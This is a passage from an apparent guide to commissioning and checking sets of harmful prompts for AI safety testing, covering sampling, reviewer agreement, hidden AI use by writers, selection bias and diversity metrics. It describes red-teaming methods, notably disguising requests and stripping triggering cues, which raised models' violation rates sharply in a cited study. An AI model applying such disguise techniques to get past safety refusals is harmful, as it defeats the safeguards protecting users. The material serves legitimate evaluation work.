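Each vendor supplied about 8,000 English prompts, so a defect rate of 2% would mean about 160 bad prompts. If these were spread evenly over the 12 hazard categories, they would hardly affect the score. But if all 160 were in one category, they would make up 24% of the vendor's 667 prompts in that category. If none of them could elicit a violation, a true violation rate of 3% would be measured as 2.3%. The client should therefore draw a separate sample from each category rather than one sample from the whole file.

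The rule of three also assumes that reviewers recognise every defect they see. If they notice only 80% of them, 450 prompts count as 360, and the upper limit on the defect rate rises from 0.7% to 0.8%. The sample also has to be random, so the vendor must not choose it. The result applies only to the defects reviewers were looking for. AILuminate's volunteers were checking realism and may not have noticed if a prompt was in the wrong category.

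A client can also use the rule to work out how many prompts to review. To rule out a defect rate above 1% for each of three vendors, reviewers have to read 300 prompts per vendor and find no defects. At two minutes a prompt, the 900 prompts take 30 hours, or $600 at $20 an hour. Doing the same for each of four languages would take 120 hours.

If the reviewers find six defects in a sample of 300, the best estimate is that 2% of the vendor's prompts are defective, and the true figure is probably between 1% and 4%. Correcting those six prompts leaves any defects in the thousands that nobody has read, so the contract should let the client return the whole batch when the sample contains more than an agreed number of defects.

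People can check every item in a small dataset. *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,000 records of AI agents at work, describes an audit in which two reviewers examined every record and a third settled their disagreements. The reviewers changed the "safe" or "unsafe" verdict on only five records. A random sample of 150 records would have had a 44% chance of missing all five. However, the reviewers were on the team that built the benchmark, and outsiders might have found more to correct.

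### When reviewers disagree

Two people should read at least part of the sample independently, because one person's judgments can't show whether the instructions are clear. The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of prompts on which they made the same decision, but it can be misleading when nearly all prompts are acceptable.

Suppose two reviewers read 100 prompts. Both accept 92, both reject 2, and they disagree on the other 6. They agree on 94% of the prompts, which sounds excellent. But each accepts 95 prompts and rejects 5, and two people who did so at random would agree 90.5% of the time:

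0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance:

kappa = (0.94 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.37

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The value is low because the two reviewers agreed on only two of the eight prompts that at least one of them rejected. In *MPIB*, two physicians gave the same severity grade to 90.7% of 300 model responses, yet the reported kappa is 0.62.

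Low agreement can mean that a reviewer is careless or needs training, or that the policy doesn't settle the question. AILuminate, for instance, allows a character in a story to encourage a crime. Two reviewers who have both read that policy correctly could still disagree about a prompt that asks for a scene in which one bank robber encourages another. One might reject the prompt because the scene would be allowed, while the other might accept it because a model could add a usable plan for the robbery.

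When two reviewers disagree, the client can ask which rule each of them applied. If one overlooked a rule, that person needs training. If they relied on different rules, or couldn't find one that fits, the client has to clarify the policy and have them read the affected prompts again. A majority vote would produce a decision on every prompt but hide the gap in the policy, which would also affect the judge's ratings of the model's responses. Under AILuminate's guidance, raters should assume benign intent when a case is truly ambiguous, and flag it for further review if they still can't decide.

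Experts still need clear rules. For *Bloom* (2025), an AI tool that helps people change their habits, experts labelled 100 test examples as safe or harmful. When the developers reviewed the labels, they found that the experts had marked seven harmful examples as safe because they had misunderstood difficult edge cases.

A change of policy can overturn even more labels. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes a program that checks content against a written policy. When the program found a violation that an older dataset's label did not reflect, three people reviewed the case and changed the label only if all three agreed with the program. The paper reports label-change rates of 14.67% and 14.44% in two well-known datasets. The reviewers had seen the program's reasoning, which may have influenced them, and they looked only for missed violations. The original labellers were not necessarily careless, since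 they had not worked with these policies.

### Writers who use AI without saying so

A prompt can pass all six checks even if its supposed author had a chatbot write it. In September 2026, Cox reported that several contractors on OpenAI's projects had lost their jobs for using AI. One contractor described using AI as "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP". Two of the contractors Cox interviewed had worked for Mercor, which said that its contracts ban the use of language models and that it immediately removes anyone it catches using them.

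Written instructions forbid the people who check these contractors' work from using GPTZero or any other AI detector, because such tools "are not reliable". They must instead look for a pattern of signs, such as repeated words, punctuation typical of AI and very fast work. They are also not allowed to tell contractors what made them suspicious, because that would make AI use easier to hide.

Nobody has measured how many writers of harmful prompts use AI in secret. The closest evidence comes from crowdworkers who answer surveys. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin gave 250 people in the United States a survey about drones (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026). They recorded when participants copied the questions and pasted in text from elsewhere, and asked them at the end whether they had used AI. On the standard survey, they suspected AI use by 8% of participants on Prolific, a platform popular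 with researchers, and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. No one on Prolific admitted to it. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together.

Researchers' experience falls between these two figures. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed AI-written text. The most experienced researchers noticed it more often, so others may have missed it. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

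A writer could also leave the whole job to an AI agent, a program that operates the web browser on its own. The evidence on how often this happens is mixed. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found that between 6% and 41% of participants on seven platforms failed tests for AI, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a more reassuring study by Prolific's staff, whose detection tool caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. By the rule of three, the tool could still miss up to about 2.4% of AI-completed surveys and wrongly flag up to about 2.4% of human ones, at 95% confidence.

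In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) tested nine agents and found no single check that reliably detected all of them. Written answers distinguished the agents from people better than timing or multiple-choice answers did. This is useful for checking delivered prompts, which consist entirely of written text, but the client needs genuine human-written prompts for comparison.

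People hired to write harmful prompts may use AI less than survey respondents do, because many chatbots refuse to write such prompts. However, low piece rates encourage them to use it. Writers probably use AI most in the milder categories, where chatbots refuse less often, so the share of AI-written text may differ greatly between categories.

Undisclosed AI use matters partly because it makes the prompts less varied in style. Xu and Malkin found that suspected AI answers each covered a median of four themes, compared with one for the other answers, but were more similar to each other. Their average similarity in meaning was 0.535, against 0.347 for the other answers, on a scale where 1 is the closest possible match. A reviewer who reads prompts one at a time could therefore think each one is good without noticing how similar they are.

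The choice of model used to write prompts can also affect the results. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024) describes a test in which seven language models each wrote 1,000 questions designed to draw out prejudice against women. The fairness ranking of four chatbots depended on which model had written the questions. If writers secretly use a chatbot, the client can't find out which one they used.

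If writers use a chatbot to produce the prompts, it is also false to claim that people wrote the set. A developer that reports a 2% violation rate on "prompts by human experts" offers evidence about how its model handles human attackers, and that evidence is much weaker if a chatbot wrote half of the prompts. A client who wants to compare human prompts with machine-written ones may end up comparing two sets of machine-written prompts.

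Automatic detectors are a poor basis for dismissing anyone. Suppose 6 of a vendor's 60 writers use AI, and a detector catches 5 of them but also flags one in ten of the others. Roughly half of the ten or so people it flags will not have used AI. Human judgment helps, but it isn't reliable enough either. Of the participants whom Xu and Malkin's two raters suspected, 80% also copied and pasted or admitted to using AI, and these participants had little reason to disguise their text.

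Technical barriers to AI use can backfire. When Xu and Malkin blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, suspected AI use fell, though only to at least 27.5% of participants, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy. On Prolific, none of the 50 people asked not to use AI were suspected of using it, compared with four in the standard survey. That difference is small enough that it could be due to chance, but the request is easy to add.

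Even if the brief forbids AI, writers should be able to disclose that they used it without losing pay for work they have already done. If a writer's prompts look suspicious as a group, a reviewer can ask how the writer came up with a few of them, or look at earlier drafts. Recording keystrokes would provide better evidence, but writers have to agree to it, and some honest ones will paste in text they wrote in another program.

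### Keeping only the prompts that work

After these checks, a client may want to remove the prompts that every model refuses, because they seem to be a waste of money. Clients often do this by testing the prompts on one model and keeping only those that produce a violation. The resulting set is especially hard for that model, which makes comparisons with other models unfair.

Suppose a client tests three models on 1,000 prompts. Model A, its successor A2 and a competitor's model B each break the policy on 100 prompts, a violation rate of 10%. A2 fails on 60 of the prompts that A failed, because the two models had similar training. B fails on only 30 of them. The client keeps the 100 prompts that A failed.

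| Model | Violation rate on all 1,000 prompts | Violation rate on the 100 that defeated A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 100% |
| A2 | 10% | 60% |
| B | 10% | 30% |

B now looks twice as safe as A2, although they are equally safe on the full set. A's developer could also announce that A2 has 40% fewer violations than A, even though nothing has improved.

Chance makes this worse, because a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time. If A has a 50% chance of breaking the policy on each of 200 prompts and never breaks it on the other 800, one test will find about 100 violations. If the client keeps only the prompts that produced those violations and tests A again, A will fail on about 50 of them, so its violation rate will seem to have halved even though the model hasn't changed.

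The best measurements of this bias come from tests of ability. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, simulated keeping only the programming tasks that fewer than half of a panel of models solved. On those tasks, a model on a panel of eight scored 4.07 percentage points lower than it would have if an outside model had taken its place. With a panel of 96, the difference was 0.39 points.

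Li also found a smaller effect on related models that had no vote. When half of an eight-model panel came from one family, other models in that family scored 0.66 points lower than they did with a more mixed panel. Safety tests may give different numbers, but when a client filters with a single model, that model has the only vote, so its score is likely to be lowered more than it would be on a panel.

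Filtering can also raise the share of disputed cases in a set. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) used 18 models in turn to remove easy questions from four language tests. The remaining questions were harder for almost every model, especially those built on the same base as the filtering model, and the ranking of the models changed with the filter. Human labellers had also disagreed on an unusually large share of the remaining questions. With harmful prompts, the equivalent would be a set full of requests like the bank robbery scene, where a "violation" may reflect the policy more than the model's behaviour.

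The bias can arise even if the client never filters the prompts. If writers can try their drafts on a model, and especially if they earn a bonus for each success, they will deliver prompts that exploit that model's weaknesses. The client should ask the vendor which models the writers had access to.

Selection can also favour the models used to choose the prompts. Souly and colleagues kept only prompts that the leading models of the time refused. This makes sense in a test of jailbreaks, because if a model answers once the jailbreak is applied, the jailbreak is probably the reason. But in an ordinary safety test, those models would have a violation rate close to zero on this set.

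Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that a success rate is an estimate for some larger population of prompts, and that two rates are comparable only if it makes sense to compare their populations. One such population is requests for help with fraud. If a set contains only the fraud requests that succeeded against model A in March, its success rate describes a different population, which few readers care about.

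A client can avoid most of the bias by accepting prompts that fit the brief, regardless of how a model responds to them. If the client also needs a harder set to find weaknesses, it can group the successful prompts separately and report results for both sets. For a hard set that compares models fairly, the client should select prompts using models from several developers, excluding the models it plans to compare and any closely related models.

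Whoever publishes the score should name the panel, state the rule for keeping a prompt, and report how many prompts each check removed from each category. Such openness would be unusual. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that only 72 specify which risks they leave out.

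## Measuring how varied the prompts are

A delivered set of prompts can pass every check on individual prompts and still be repetitive. If 1,000 well-written prompts all request the same thing, their violation rate measures only how a model handles that request.

### Four kinds of variety

| Kind | Question | Example of low variety |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | What does the user want? | Every fraud prompt is about fake invoices |
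| Tactic | How does the user try to get it? | Every user claims to be writing a novel |
| Wording and format | What does the text look like? | Every prompt is one sentence that starts with "Write a guide to" |
| Writers | Who wrote it? | Two people wrote half of the set |

A set of prompts can score well on one measure of variety and badly on another. If 1,000 people each ask in their own words how to get into a cinema for free, the wording and the writers vary a great deal but the harm doesn't. If one writer puts "Write a guide to" before each of 1,000 crimes on a list, only the harm varies.

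Software that writes attacks has the same problem. *RedTopic* (2025) describes an earlier method that rewarded variety in words and sentences but still produced prompts on a narrow range of topics. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) points out that prompts can be far apart in their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, without differing in attack style or type of risk.

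"Varied" can also mean three things within each kind. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) separates the number of categories in a set, how evenly the items fill them, and how different the categories are from one another. A fraud set with 20 schemes is uneven if 90% of the prompts are about fake invoices. If all 20 schemes involve invoices, the categories are too similar.

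### Counting prompts that have labels

Harms, tactics and writers can all have labels or codes, so a client can count them. The raw number of labels is misleading when a few of them dominate. Ecologists have the same difficulty with species, and Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, describe their solution, the effective number:

effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of prompts with label i. If four tactics each account for a quarter of the prompts, the effective number is 4. If one tactic accounts for 70% and the other three for 10% each, the effective number is about 2.6.

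Weidinger and colleagues divided three collections of red-team conversations into 20 clusters. By the same formula, the effective number of clusters is about 10 for STAR, 11 for the Anthropic attacks and 13 for DEF CON. Although 324 people attacked Anthropic's models, the effective number of writers is at most 116, because about 50 of them wrote most of the attacks.

### Four measures and four prompts

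Wording and meaning have no ready-made labels, so a client has to compare the texts themselves. Four short prompts are enough to show how the common measures work:

1. How do I enter a cinema without paying?
2. What gets me into films for free?
3. How do I forge a doctor's note?
4. How do I read my sister's messages?

The two cinema prompts are paraphrases, and the other two request something else.

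The simplest measure looks for repeated word sequences, or n-grams. With sequences of two words, the calculation is:

distinct word pairs ÷ all word pairs = 21 ÷ 25 = 0.84

A score of 1 would mean that no word pair occurs twice. Here "how do" and "do I" each occur three times, in prompts with three different requests, and this shared opening lowers the score. The paraphrases repeat the same request but have no word pair in common, so the measure doesn't detect the repetition.

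A faster alternative is to compress the file and divide its original size by its compressed size, since repetitive text shrinks more. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) found that this ratio agrees closely with most n-gram measures. If software first replaces every word with its part of speech, the ratio also reflects repeated sentence patterns, such as "How do I" followed by any verb.

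Embeddings can reveal paraphrases. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. Suppose the cinema prompts have a similarity of 0.9 and every other pair has 0, which is tidier than real embeddings would be. The average distance over the six pairs is:

sum of (1 − similarity) ÷ number of pairs = (0.1 + 5 × 1) ÷ 6 = 0.85

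To find the share of near-duplicates, the client chooses a similarity threshold and counts the prompts that score above it when compared with at least one other prompt. With a threshold of 0.85, both cinema prompts count, so the share is 2 ÷ 4 = 50%.

The Vendi score extends the effective number to items without labels. The client makes a table of the similarity between every two prompts, with 1 for each prompt and itself, and divides every entry by the number of prompts. Software then finds the table's eigenvalues, which add up to 1 and replace the shares pᵢ in the formula. Similar prompts produce one large share and one or more small ones.

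In the example, the doctor's note and the sister's messages contribute 0.25 each. The cinema prompts contribute (1 + 0.9) ÷ 4 = 0.475 and (1 − 0.9) ÷ 4 = 0.025.

Vendi score = exp(−(0.475 ln 0.475 + 0.025 ln 0.025 + 2 × 0.25 ln 0.25)) ≈ 3.12

Four unrelated prompts would score 4. If the two cinema prompts were identical, the score would be 2.83 rather than 3, because one request would make up half of the set.

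### Why average distance is a poor choice

Friedman and Dieng point out that average distance becomes less sensitive as variety increases. Suppose a large set consists of m unrelated requests, each repeated equally often. The average distance is about 1 − 1/m, so increasing m from 10 to 100 raises it only from 0.90 to 0.99, while the Vendi score rises from 10 to 100.

Average distance can even rank a less varied set above a more varied one. In a set of 1,000 different fraud prompts, every two prompts might have a similarity of 0.6 because they share a topic, which makes the average distance 0.4. A set with 500 copies of one request and 500 copies of an unrelated one would have a higher average distance, 0.5. The Vendi score ranks the two sets correctly, at about 31 for the fraud prompts and 2 for the copies.

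Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding measures of variety, first on artificial data and then on Wikipedia sentences. They built sequences of five sets in which only one aspect of variety increased, and checked whether each measure ranked the sets correctly. On the Wikipedia sentences, graph entropy, which uses the pattern of each text's distances to all the others, did best, with an average rank correlation of 0.88 (1 is a perfect order). The Vendi score reached 0.77. Su and colleagues advise against average distance, the most popular measure, which did only about half as well on the Wikipedia sentences as on the artificial data.

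The embedding model matters too. Average distance was poor at detecting both more topics and a more even spread with one model, but reasonably good with another. Su and colleagues didn't test harmful prompts, which are often closer in subject than Wikipedia topics. A client should therefore try two embedding models and check whether they rank the vendors in the same order.

### How to inflate the scores

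A vendor that knows which measure the client uses can raise the score without any new ideas.

| Measure | Easy way to improve the score | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct word sequences | Add random names, dates and places | Remove such details before measuring |
| Average distance | Add a few prompts on remote subjects | Measure each hazard category separately |
| Share of near-duplicates | Reword each copy until it falls just below the threshold | Use several thresholds |
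| Vendi score | Put a different irrelevant story before the same request | Measure the request without the story |

The irrelevant story can improve all four scores, because an embedding represents the whole text. A client can guard against this by measuring only how varied the requests are, using the reviewers' one-sentence descriptions from the quality check. If "a plan for slipping past the staff" fits 200 prompts, they all make the same request, however different their stories are.

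Text length can affect a diversity score without any attempt to cheat. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* compared news articles with their first three sentences. On an n-gram score with a maximum of 4, the full articles scored 2.64 and their openings 3.04. The longer texts look less varied because common words and phrases have more chances to recur. A vendor that writes short prompts would score higher for the same reason.

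Mixing subjects also raises the score. Su, Velayuthan and colleagues (2026, *emb-diversity*) measured a Vendi score of 90 for 1,000 lines of news. When they replaced part of the news with scientific abstracts, computer code and YouTube text, keeping the total at 1,000 lines, the score rose to 203. They used only lines of 201 to 300 characters so that length wouldn't distort the result.

The brief determines much of this mix. Ghosh and colleagues map AILuminate's prompts by meaning, using software that found 13 clusters. GPT-4 labelled two of them "violent crimes" and another two "intellectual property", both hazard categories that the suppliers had to cover. If a supplier fills its quotas, its prompts will look varied on such a map even if those within each category are nearly the same.

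The size of the set matters most for near-duplicates, because every added prompt could match an earlier one. Suppose 94% of the prompts in a set of 520 have no near-duplicate. If every two prompts are equally likely to match, the share without a match in a set of 12,000 would be:

0.94^(11,999 ÷ 519) ≈ 24%

A larger set of prompts can score as less varied even if its writers are just as inventive. To compare two vendors, a client should draw equally large random samples of prompts, with similar lengths and the same hazard category and persona. Repeating the draw several times shows how much the score varies by chance.

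### Duplicates in AdvBench and HarmBench

In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) measured repetition in AdvBench and HarmBench, another public set that safety researchers use widely. They counted a prompt as unique if its similarity to every other prompt in the set was below a given threshold. For comparison, they took samples of the same size from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

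| Set | Similarity threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.99 | Over 11% duplicated |
| AdvBench | 0.95 | Over 45% duplicated |
| AdvBench | 0.85 | About 11% unique |
| GSM8K, same size as AdvBench | 0.85 | Nearly 94% unique |
| HarmBench | 0.85 | 16% duplicated |
| GSM8K, same size as HarmBench | 0.85 | 3.5% duplicated |

The 11% unique result means that about 57 of AdvBench's 520 prompts have no close match. The other 463 form groups, so the set contains more than 57 different requests. It would have 58 if those prompts all belonged to one group, and about 288 if they were nearly all in pairs.

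Golchin and Wetter chose mathematics problems as a lenient standard because nobody expects them to be unusual, but the comparison is unfair to the safety sets in one respect. A mathematics problem usually tells a short story, while an AdvBench prompt is typically a single sentence about something illegal. Two problems that require the same sum can have very different embeddings because one is about apples and the other about trains. Short prompts have fewer such details to separate their embeddings. The samples were also matched in size but not in text length or range of subjects, and there is no agreed threshold for how similar two prompts must be to count as duplicates.

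The gap between 11% and 94% therefore exaggerates how much more repetitive AdvBench is. But the comparison with mathematics doesn't affect the results at 0.95 and 0.99, because texts that similar are likely to be near-copies whatever their subject. Souly and colleagues counted two dozen requests for bomb-making instructions in AdvBench, which is consistent with that. The problem is much milder in HarmBench.

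Golchin and Wetter work for Labelbox, a data company that may benefit if buyers stop trusting free datasets. Their figures also don't directly measure the variety of commissioned prompts, because a language model wrote AdvBench and no client checked it against a contract. MLCommons included variety of meaning in its quality checks for AILuminate, but Ghosh and colleagues report no score for it.

### Human and machine prompts compared

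How much people and models differ in the variety of their writing depends on what one measures. In *emb-diversity*, Su and colleagues compared about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. The two sets were nearly equally varied in meaning, with Vendi scores of 89.0 for people and 83.8 for models. The scores were 3.3 and 1.57 when they used an embedding model that represents style. A client that measured only meaning would have missed most of the difference. The two scales aren't comparable, so these numbers don't show that either set varied more in meaning than in style.

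Quaye and colleagues compared human-written and machine-written prompts for image generators by the places the prompts name. They report entropy, from which the effective number of places can be calculated.

| Set | Prompts | Different places | Effective number of places |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 58 | 39 |
| Models with a human prompt as a seed | about 1,000 | 186 | 81 |
| Models with an assigned tactic | about 1,000 | 130 | 64 |
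| Models with both | 27,650 | 535 | 179 |

The first three sets are about the same size, so set size does not explain why the model-written prompts mention more places than the human-written ones. A set that mentions more places does not necessarily cover more harms.

### Getting more varied prompts

A client can influence variety more before the writing starts than afterwards. Feffer and colleagues argue that the instructions limit which harms an exercise can find. They also cite research on other creative tasks in which telling people to "be creative" helped, though how much depended on the other constraints. A brief that only asks for diverse prompts leaves each writer to decide what that means.

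Assigning tactics is more reliable. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) used a model to fill a grid of ten risk categories and ten attack styles, with one prompt for each combination. Software steered new attempts towards the combinations with the weakest prompts. STAR's assigned instructions do much the same for human writers, and empty cells in a grid show which combinations are still missing. The *Rainbow Teaming* grid guarantees variety only in risk category and attack style. The method also rejected new prompts whose wording was too close to the prompt they came from, but that rule doesn't prevent similar prompts in different cells.

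Instructions about sentence structure affect a language model's wording more than a persona does. In *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?* (2026), language models wrote queries for an online shop. Giving them a persona changed the share of distinct word pairs by no more than 0.003, whereas instructions about syntax clearly increased variety overall. With the syntax instructions, two models became much more varied, three stayed close to their usual phrasing and one became more repetitive. If a vendor drafts prompts with a model, the client should ask for a sample to measure before assuming that such instructions work.

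The evidence on seed prompts is mixed. In Quaye and colleagues' study, models named more places when given a human seed than when given only a tactic. But Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025) argue in *AutoRed* that prompts made from seeds stay too close to them in meaning. They instead generated prompts from descriptions of invented people, and these prompts fell in different parts of a map of prompts by meaning. Several of the seed-based methods on that map only disguise an existing request, so it is unsurprising that their results stayed close to the original.

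New harms require new seeds, so a high number of prompts per seed is a rough warning that a set may be repetitive. Quaye and colleagues' set had about 28 prompts per seed, and Toloka's had 60. A client worried about repetition can order more seeds and fewer variants of each.

There is good reason to cap the number of prompts per writer, but little direct evidence that a cap helps. Su and colleagues took no more than five sentences from any Wikipedia article, so that no single article could dominate a topic, but they did not measure how much this helped. If prompts have anonymous writer codes, a client can test a cap by drawing two samples of 500 prompts from one hazard category, one without restrictions and one with at most ten prompts per writer, and comparing their Vendi scores. If the capped sample scores clearly higher, a few writers are making the set repetitive. Those writers' prompts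 also add less precision to a safety score than the same number from different people, which statisticians call the design effect.

Adding writers helps most when they know different things. Weidinger and colleagues expected people to be more familiar with the stereotypes and insults aimed at their own group. They had members of a group write half of the attacks on it and outsiders write the other half. A client can split the work the same way and measure how varied each half is, instead of assuming that a diverse team writes diverse prompts.

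Feedback during the work can help writers find and fill gaps. In *Exploring Empty Spaces*, Yeh, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave 18 professional red teamers at Apple a map of 1,000 prompts from an Anthropic dataset. Sparse areas on the map showed where few similar prompts existed, and three tools helped the red teamers write new ones. They worked for about 24 minutes each and produced 1,218 prompts in total. Most of the red teamers filled different gaps from their colleagues, which suggests that additional people add variety even when they share an employer and use the same tools.

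The study had no group that worked without the map, and the participants rated the variety of the results themselves. Their comments also show that filling a gap isn't always an improvement. One tool, which blended two existing prompts, combined a request for stolen credit card numbers with a question about Donald Trump, and the result was new but didn't make much sense. One participant found that the language model kept the sentence structure "so similar". A client that uses such a map should check each batch for variety in wording as well as meaning, and have a person decide whether an empty area contains anything a user might plausibly request.

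## Judging whether the prompts are realistic

A varied set of prompts can still consist of requests that nobody would make, so clients ask for realistic prompts. "Realistic" can mean that a prompt reads like something a user would type, that the set has the same mix of requests as real misuse, or that the prompts are as skilful as a determined attacker's.

| Kind of realism | Question | Evidence | What it leaves open |
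|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Would a user type this? | Readers' ratings, logs of real chats | How often anyone makes the request |
| Mix | Is each kind of request as common in the set as in real use? | Samples of real traffic | How the model handles rare, severe requests |
| Skill | Would a determined attacker do better? | Attacks by skilled testers | How many users have that skill |

The aim of matching what most users type can conflict with the aim of including skilful attempts. Someone who wants to see a film for free might type "how do i get into the cinema without paying". A more skilful user might pose as a cinema manager and ask where the ticket checks are weakest. If most people ask directly, a set made up mostly of prompts like the second one doesn't represent typical use.

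Suppose 95% of people who want help with petty crime ask outright, and a chatbot breaks the policy on 1% of their requests. The other 5% disguise what they want, and the chatbot breaks the policy on 40% of theirs.

violation rate in real misuse = 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 40% ≈ 3%

A set with a realistic mix of prompts would give a violation rate of about 3%, and a set of disguised requests would give 40%. Both rates are correct, but they measure different things. Disguised requests cause two-thirds of the violations in the realistic mix, but a sample of 200 prompts would contain only ten of them, which makes it a poor way to study the chatbot's main weakness.

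The kind of realism that matters most depends on the harm. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz cares little whether someone can trick a model into hateful statements, as long as hateful output is rare in practice. That is reasonable for hate, where the damage grows with the number of responses, but not for biological weapons, where one useful answer to one skilled attacker could be a disaster.

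A client can also study wording and skill separately. In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026), a language model rewords each harmful request as an ordinary chat message, with instructions not to soften it or add persuasion. The researchers apply attack techniques in a separate step. A client who orders a plain and a disguised version of every request can compare the two violation rates to see how much the disguise matters.

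### Readers' ratings and length comparisons

The simplest check on wording is to have people rate the prompts, as MLCommons' volunteers did for AILuminate. But most raters have never seen what a fraudster types into a chatbot. They can only judge whether a prompt fits their idea of how a fraudster writes, so they may reject a real message as too clumsy and accept an invented one that sounds like a fraudster on television.

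A blind comparison is harder to pass. The client pairs each delivered prompt with a real message on a similar subject and asks readers which one is real. If they pick the invented one about half the time, they can't tell the difference. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test at OpenAI on simulated work by coding agents, with a language model as the reader. The model mistook the simulation for real work in 11.6% of pairs at first, and in 49.5% after the researchers improved the simulation. For prompts, the hard part is finding enough real harmful messages for the pairs.

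Software can compare measurable features such as length. Ghosh and colleagues plotted the character counts of AILuminate's prompts beside those for two other collections. One contains a million conversations from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people try out chatbots. The other is WildGuardMix, a mostly synthetic set that developers commonly use.

A plot of prompt lengths can show when a vendor's prompts are all far longer than a normal message. But similar lengths are weak evidence of realism, since a request for a cake recipe can be as long as a request for help with fraud. Most Chatbot Arena conversations are harmless, so the plot mainly compares harmful prompts with harmless ones. A match with WildGuardMix would show only that two sets of invented prompts are similar in length.

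Ghosh and colleagues also removed unusually long and short texts from the two comparison collections but not from their own prompts. Some of the removed texts may be the long, elaborate messages people write when trying hard to get past a refusal. A client who compares lengths should apply the same cut-off to every set, because the cut-off can change the result. For example, *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) reports an average length of 16 tokens (words or pieces of words) for 250 harmful requests, nearly all from AdvBench, HarmBench and similar public sets. The researchers had first dropped every request over 64 tokens, so the average doesn't show how long the prompts in those sets usually are.

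### Harmful requests in real chats

Logs of real chats are better evidence of how people write than a reader's intuition. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) combines 2.2 million conversations from six collections. Almost 90% came from Chatbot Arena and WildChat, a project that gave people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish their chats. The rest included conversations from the DEF CON hacking events.

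Creo and colleagues used scores from automatic classifiers that rated how toxic each side of a conversation was, from 0 to 1. They counted a conversation as an attack if the user's side scored above 0.5, and as a successful attack if the chatbot's side did too. By this method, about 5% of the conversations were attacks, and a third of those succeeded.

They then compared attacks with normal conversations in a sample of about 104,000, using measures such as length, vocabulary, readability and how predictable the text was. Only three of the 36 comparisons showed even a small difference, and the largest was in length. When a user's message from a successful attack is randomly paired with one from a normal conversation, the attacker's is longer roughly 60% of the time.

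People who are openly offensive to a chatbot seem to write much like everyone else, which is a good reason to use everyday wording in prompts that imitate naive users.

The study is much weaker evidence about disguised requests, because it sorts conversations by toxic language, not by what the user wanted. A polite request for help with fraud, or "How do I get into a cinema without a ticket?", would probably count as normal, while "What's the capital of France, you idiot?" might count as an attack. Creo and colleagues conclude that there is a practical limit to how complex real attacks get, but their data support this only for attackers who use toxic language.

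WildChat's logs date from April 2023 to May 2024, and users may have since learned to word their requests differently. People who knew their chats would be published also had good reason to leave out their worst requests.

Even a complete and current log would leave many cases unsettled, because it contains a user's question but often not the motive. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) pairs identical questions with harmless and malicious motives. For example, one question is about what to do when meeting a wild animal in a suburb, and in the malicious version the user plans to provoke or capture the animal for fun.

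### Triggering cues

Golchin and Wetter argue that widely used public sets of harmful prompts are unrealistic because they overuse triggering cues, which are words or phrases that openly signal harmful intent. They examined the 40 most frequent words, word pairs and three-word phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench combined. Some cues, such as "steal", are negative in almost any context, while others, such as "without getting caught", become suspicious in context. By this standard, even "How do I get into a cinema without a ticket and not get caught?" contains a cue.

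To measure how the cues affect safety scores, Golchin and Wetter rewrote the prompts without them, kept the harmful aim, and tested both versions on ten models. The mean violation rate rose from 3.86% to 87.54% on AdvBench, with near-duplicates removed, and from 10.55% to 79.10% on HarmBench. They conclude that the models had mostly been responding to the cues rather than the harm when they refused, so earlier tests made them look safer than they were.

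This conclusion depends on whether the rewritten prompts still aim at the same real harm, and the only judge of that was an automated one, GPT-5.1. It counted a response to a rewritten prompt as a violation only if the response was both unsafe given the original aim and practical in the real world. GPT-5.1 had also rewritten the prompts, so a misunderstanding in the rewriting could have carried over into the judging.

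Three human experts checked 100 of the responses. The judge agreed with their majority verdict on safety in 90% of cases, while the experts agreed with one another in 82% on average. Most responses fell into one class, which raises agreement by chance, so the 90% is less impressive than it sounds.

Still, mistakes by the judge can't explain most of the rise. Even if it had wrongly counted a tenth of all responses as violations, the rate on AdvBench would be about 78%. A more direct test of whether the rewriting kept the original intent would be to show the new requests to people who haven't seen the originals, ask what the user wants, and check whether they name the original harm.

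Removing a cue can also change what a good answer is. Someone who asks where a cinema checks tickets could be planning to sneak in or starting a job there. Some of the new violations might therefore be acceptable answers under a policy like AILuminate's, which allows common knowledge.

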